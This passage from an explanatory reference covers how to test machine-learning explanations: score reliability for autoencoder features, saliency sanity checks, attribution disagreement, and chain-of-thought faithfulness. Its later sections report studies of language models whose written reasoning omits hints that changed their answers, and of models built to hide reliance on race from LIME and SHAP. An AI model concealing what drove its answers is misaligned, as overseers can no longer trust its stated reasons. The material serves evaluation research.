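| Explaining model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Every score had poor reliability when the text or the draw changed. The values at or below zero mean that a feature's simulation or purity score on one draw did not predict its score on the next. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, which is worrying because a paraphrase should mean the same thing.

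For one Pythia feature, five draws produced almost identical explanations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The difference must have come mainly from the passages used to test the explanations.

Scores can reasonably depend somewhat on the text used, since a feature for computer code may be hard to assess on Wikipedia. But the rankings also differed between the Pile and C4, two general collections of text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one overlapped with the top ten on the other less than expected by chance.

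Van der Ben and colleagues then compared these effects with that of switching among three autoencoder designs. In seven of the eight combinations of score and language model, design accounted for 3% or less of the variation they attributed to the five sources. The exception was detection on Apertus, for which they give 15% in one place and 11% in another. There, design mattered about as much as the wording or the random draw, and much less than the text. A paper may therefore report a better score for a new design only because it used different text.

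The study is limited to one scoring model, one layer of each language model and at most 267 features per condition. The simulation results may also not apply to the original method, because van der Ben and colleagues describe the score as token by token but ask for one number per passage in the prompt they print. Finally, they tested whether scores are repeatable. A good measure must be repeatable, but a score could also be perfectly repeatable because every test has the same flaw.

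### Scoring an explanation without reading it

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, December 2026) found a flaw of this kind in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Each test typically has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that do not. Software marks some tokens in every passage, and the scoring model decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

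The software chooses the marks differently for the two kinds of passage. In an activating passage, it marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. In a non-activating passage, it marks random tokens. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, including those below the 30% threshold. Non-activating passages therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in activating passages. For one feature, every activating passage had one mark and every non-activating passage had two, so anyone could get all 25 answers right by counting the marks.

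Chen measured performance by balanced accuracy:

$$BA = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of activating passages accepted} + \text{share of the others rejected}\right)$$

Balanced accuracy prevents a scorer from doing well by always answering yes. With 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones, such a scorer would be right 80% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

Across 1,001 tests of 500 features from GPT-2 small, a rule that only counts marks scored 0.969, while language models that had the explanations scored 0.838 in the stored results. The rule had an advantage because Chen supplied the number of marks that non-activating passages carry. A second rule estimated this number from the unlabelled marks in each test and rejected the passages with the most marks. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.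 The result was inconclusive on 27 tests from a different model, Gemma. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them using a version of Neuronpedia's software.

Simulation has a similar weakness. OpenAI's test sets list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Across 400 neurons, a rule that predicted 1 throughout those five passages and 0 elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 could not have exploited the order because it did not see it, but the comparison shows that a correlation of 0.16 is weak evidence for an explanation.

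This does not show that the language models were counting marks. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that both kinds of passage had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's accuracy fell to 0.499, no better than guessing, while that of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001.

Chen concludes that the level of a score on these data provides little information about the explanation, but does not claim that published rankings are wrong. Removing the cue hardly changed the gap between autoencoders in the one published comparison that Chen could rescore. A preregistered test on 49 features also did not show that flaws in the stored passages changed the order of simulation scores. But that test was weak. When Chen planted a cue in real data, the test missed it in all 200 trials. The rankings may be sound, but these results are not strong evidence that they are.

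### Features from networks that have learned nothing

An explanation can also be accurate without revealing anything a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of several Pythia models with random numbers, a check that researchers had already used on attribution maps. They trained autoencoders on both the normal and the randomised models and scored explanations of 100 features from each autoencoder. The fuzzing scores were similar in many settings. The results overlapped for the largest model (6.9 billion weights) and showed a clearer gap for the smallest.

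The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word consistently, so an autoencoder can find a feature that activates on "trainers" or "papers", which a language model can easily explain. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word in the trained model a new random representation every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. Features from the trained models were more complex, especially in later layers, where they tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may capture things that only trained models have learned, but they argue that a high average score does not show this.

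Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead. They fixed some of its weights at random values, or kept them close to their starting values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, though the figures come from a single training run. In a separate experiment on artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while reproducing 71% of the variation in the data. Intervention scoring may be better at distinguishing trained autoencoders from random ones, since Paulo and colleagues found that it gave clearly different scores to one of each.

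An average score can also hide features that are hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang found that the features that accounted for the most activation were systematically less interpretable than the rest. If every feature counts equally, thousands of minor ones can outweigh the few that matter most in an analysis.

### Safeguards

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several random draws and reporting the ICC, along with the text, the number of draws and the explaining model. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5. Averaging over draws can help. For *k* draws, the standard formula for the reliability of an average is

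$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \times \text{ICC}}{1+(k-1)\times\text{ICC}}$$

Averaging five draws would raise the ICC for detection on Pythia from 0.18 to about 0.5, and averaging 14 would raise it to about 0.75. Averaging would not improve the simulation scores, because their ICC of about zero means there are no stable differences to recover.

Repeated draws cannot reveal a cue that is present in every draw. To detect such a cue, Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score a rule can achieve without the explanation, and repeating the test with explanations shuffled between features. Only the real explanation should beat the rule. Chen showed that a scorer can meet this standard on passages cut at random positions, which do not reveal where the activation peaks. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations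 when given the right explanation and 0.013 when given a shuffled one. The simple position rules scored close to zero.

A feature from a random network could pass both checks, because "the word *trainers*" is a correct explanation of a feature that activates on that word. A tester who wants to know what a model has learned should therefore run the same test on a randomised copy, as Heap and colleagues recommend, and check whether the features respond to more than single words.

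## Detecting explanations that misdescribe the model

Once someone has chosen a definition of fairness, a program can detect violations of it, such as different decisions for two applicants who differ only in sex. What to look for is less obvious for interpretability, because a program cannot observe whether a person understands a model. It can, however, compare the model's behaviour with what an explanation implies, and count any contradiction as an interpretability violation.

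A test can show that an explanation misdescribes the model only if the explanation implies something that could turn out to be false. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretations should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable interpretation rules out some result of a targeted test. A reproducible one identifies the same mechanism in repeated runs and on inputs unlike the training data. A predictive one specifies what the model will do in untested conditions.

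Suppose a system translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form, and researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to profession or to gender, and only a response to profession would suggest bias. A sentence about a female doctor could distinguish the two interpretations, because they predict different activations.

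Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. For sparse autoencoders, they cite a feature linked to refusing requests that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the field's standards as still evolving.

A tester can turn these standards into assertions, which are statements that a program can check:

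| What people take the explanation to mean | Assertion |
|---|---|
| This map shows what the network has learned | The map changes if random numbers replace the network's weights |
| These features mattered most | Other attribution methods name the same features |
| The model does not rely on race | The method reveals race in a model known to rely on it |
| The written reasoning gives the reasons for the answer | The reasoning mentions a hint that changed the answer |

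### Randomising the weights

For an image classifier, a feature attribution is usually a map that highlights influential pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the weights of the classifier Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end, and compared the new map with the original after each stage. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change.

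Maps made from plain gradients changed when the network's weights were randomized, as did those from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions. Maps from Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative gradients, stayed the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model. A map that doesn't depend on what the network has learned can't help anyone find a fault in the network.

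The result can depend on how the tester measures change. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, and the maps still looked similar by measures that ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction. When Adebayo and colleagues included that distinction, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, a 2025 paper that still uses the check, also reports different degrees of similarity depending on which of two standard correlations is used.

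Critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model but dispute what the check shows. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that many test images contain a single centred object. Even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, so a good method could produce similar maps for the trained and untrained networks. Yona and Greenfeld paired images, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to identify only the image from a particular group. Guided BackProp then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed the check.

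*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies another source of false alarms. Randomising only the layers nearest the output leaves the earlier layers intact. If those earlier layers ignore a patch of grass in an image, the rest of the network can't respond to it either, so an accurate map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. In tests that covered parts of images to see which affected the prediction, Guided BackProp did better than plain gradients, though it had done worse in the randomisation check.

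Passing the check is also weak evidence. Binder and colleagues proved that maps of unrelated random noise score close to the best possible result on a widely used similarity measure, because the maps have nothing in common. Running a method twice on the unchanged network would identify maps drawn at random, but not plain gradients, which can resemble noise yet come out the same each time. The check can therefore help reject a method on a suitable task, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

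### Comparing several explanations

Testers can also apply different attribution methods to the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods produce conflicting explanations. One interviewee described two explanations, one in which bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and one in which it counted against refusal.

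The researchers turned such complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that both explanations put in the same position. For the lender's points model in the deletion example, explanation A put debts first, then missed payments and the length of the loan. Explanation B put missed payments first, then recent credit applications and debts. The explanations share two of their top three features, so feature agreement is 67%, but neither shared feature is in the same position in both, so rank agreement is zero.

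Even so, both explanations were correct, because they answered different questions about the score. Two explanations must answer the same question before a disagreement between them shows that at least one is wrong. A tester who overlooks this will raise false alarms.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in broadly opposite orders. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 10% for most pairs. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions similarly (rank correlation 0.90), but the rankings of individual pixels by Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

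These measures need a baseline, just as scores for written explanations do. The COMPAS model had seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average, so a feature agreement of 70% would be no better than chance.

Explanation methods can also agree for reasons other than accuracy. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, so its consistent agreement with plain gradients on the COMPAS data is unsurprising. Developers can even train a model so that its explanations agree, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something they can control.

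If the methods disagree, the tester still has to decide which to believe. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to decide. In *WISCA*, Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025) combined the explanations, giving more weight to those of confident predictions. They tested this on six artificial datasets in which only three or four of the 10 to 75 features determined the outcome, so they knew which features the explanations should name. The combined explanation consistently matched the most reliable single method. This is useful because a tester with real data doesn't know which method is most reliable, but combining explanations can't correct an error they all share.

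### Planting a protected attribute

A regulator might inspect a lender's feature attributions, find no mention of race and conclude that the model does not use it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) tested that inference in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by building models whose decisions on real records depended entirely on race or gender. The data included COMPAS records for 6,172 defendants and German records for 1,000 loan applicants.

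LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by running the model on altered copies of a person's record, many of which look unlike any real record. "Fooling LIME and SHAP" (Slack et al., 2020) describes models designed to discriminate on realistic records but use harmless features on artificial ones. The paper reports that the explanations did not flag race or gender as important, even though each model based every real decision on one of these two attributes.

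This failure shows that leaving a protected attribute out of an explanation is not evidence that the model ignores it. The models were built to deceive LIME and SHAP, so the failure does not mean that these methods miss race in every model. A method that detects race in an openly biased model could still miss it in a model designed to conceal it, or in one that relies on neighbourhood instead.

A tester who trains a biased model, rather than writing its rule directly, can also mistake an accurate explanation for a false one. If women in the training data earn less than men, the model may learn to use income and ignore sex. An explanation that omits sex would then be accurate. The tester should therefore confirm that changing sex alone changes the model's decisions before calling the explanation wrong. Slack and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the rule themselves.

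Comparing the model's decisions across groups on real records is a simpler option for a lender worried about such concealment. The models in the experiment had an impact ratio of zero, so the first fairness test in this reference would have exposed them.

### Adding a hint

Some language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and people may treat it as an explanation of the answer. In April 2025 Anthropic tested the accuracy of these explanations by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model used a hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

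Anthropic also trained a model by rewarding it for wrong answers that matched a hint. The model learned to use the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most settings the hints appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models. When a hint changed a model's answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer would usually miss them.

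Part of the variation comes from the test itself. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods of detecting whether a text acknowledged the hint to the same 10,276 texts. The first searched for set phrases. The second passed the texts without such phrases to a panel of three language models. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table gives the percentage of texts that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

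| Method | All models | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | 74.4 | 97.5 | 66.5 |
| Phrase search and panel | 82.6 | 98.9 | 71.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7 | 68.3 | 81.0 |

Qwen ranked first of the 12 models with the panel and seventh with Claude, while OLMo rose from ninth to third. The methods differed most on hints that gave the user's own opinion. In 883 of 2,034 such cases, the phrase search and panel accepted a text that Claude rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. A text can mention the user's opinion without presenting it as a reason, so the tester has to decide whether a mention is enough.

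Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a text can leave out a hint and still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly. They took texts that had failed the hint test and replaced each with an ellipsis. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, which suggests that the model had been using the text. When they sampled repeatedly, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or marked by black squares.

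This is a fair objection to calling the whole text false, but a weaker defense of the text as an explanation. A loan applicant normally receives one explanation, not 16, and needs to know if something irrelevant changed the decision. The ellipsis test shows that the text affected the answer, but not that it described the reasons accurately.

A model could also mention every planted hint and still give misleading reasons elsewhere. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supports each answer with different reasoning.

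### From claim to verdict

Suppose the lender uses a language model that recommends approving or refusing loans and writes its reasons. The supplier claims that the written reasons include another person's opinion whenever that opinion changed the recommendation. The tester turns this claim into an assertion with a pass mark: when an added opinion changes a recommendation, the text gives that opinion as a reason at least 90% of the time.

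1. The tester selects 400 applications that the model has refused and adds "A senior colleague thinks we should approve this loan" to each. The model now approves 80 of them.
2. The tester runs the same 400 again without the added sentence. The model approves eight, which shows how often its recommendation changes by chance.
3. Two people read the 80 texts and agree that 50 give the colleague's opinion as a reason. The rate is 50/80, or 62.5%.
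4. About eight of the 80 approvals would probably have happened anyway, and a text that omitted the opinion would then be correct. Even if all eight are among the 30 omissions, the rate rises only to 50/72, or 69%. If chance accounted for twice as many, it would be 50/64, or 78%.

The assertion fails, and chance is unlikely to explain the failure. If the true rate were 90%, about seven of the 72 texts would be expected to omit the opinion, but 22 did.

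A different test could have reversed the result. Suppose a phrase search finds the word "colleague" in 74 of the 80 texts (92.5%). Some of those texts mention that the colleague favours approval but attribute the decision to the applicant's income. A tester who counted every mention would have passed the model. The test plan should therefore specify the counting rule as well as the pass mark.

The tester can report that the supplier's claim is false for this kind of opinion. Income may still have played a part in the recommendations, and the texts may still mention other influences. If the model had never followed the colleague, there would have been no cases to judge, and the tester would have had to report the claim as untested.

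### How much a program can detect

A program can randomise weights, compare rankings, train biased models and insert hints without supervision, and can repeat these tests whenever the lender retrains its model. People still have to decide what an explanation implies and which differences matter. Either a person or a language model can judge whether a sentence presents something as a reason, but Young's results show how much a language model's answer depends on its instructions and on which model is the judge.

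Testers can find faults in an explanation method more easily than they can prove that one particular explanation is wrong. Randomisation and planted attributes show that a method can mislead, but the tester must still work out whether it misled anyone about a given loan. When attributions conflict, the tester knows that the decision needs attention but not which attribution to reject. The hint test can identify a particular text as wrong, but only because the tester planted the cause. When the cause is unknown, the tester has nothing to compare the text with. Explanations that make exact predictions, such as the change stated in the lender's refusal letter, are still the easiest to check.

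An explanation that never misdescribes the model may still leave people unable to understand it. A complete printout of the 40,000 weights in the lender's neural network would change if someone randomised the weights, and it would contain any rule about race that the network had learned, but no loan officer could use it to predict the next decision. Short explanations can fail in the same way. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, many people could not reliably predict what the AI would do even when the highlighting was perfect.
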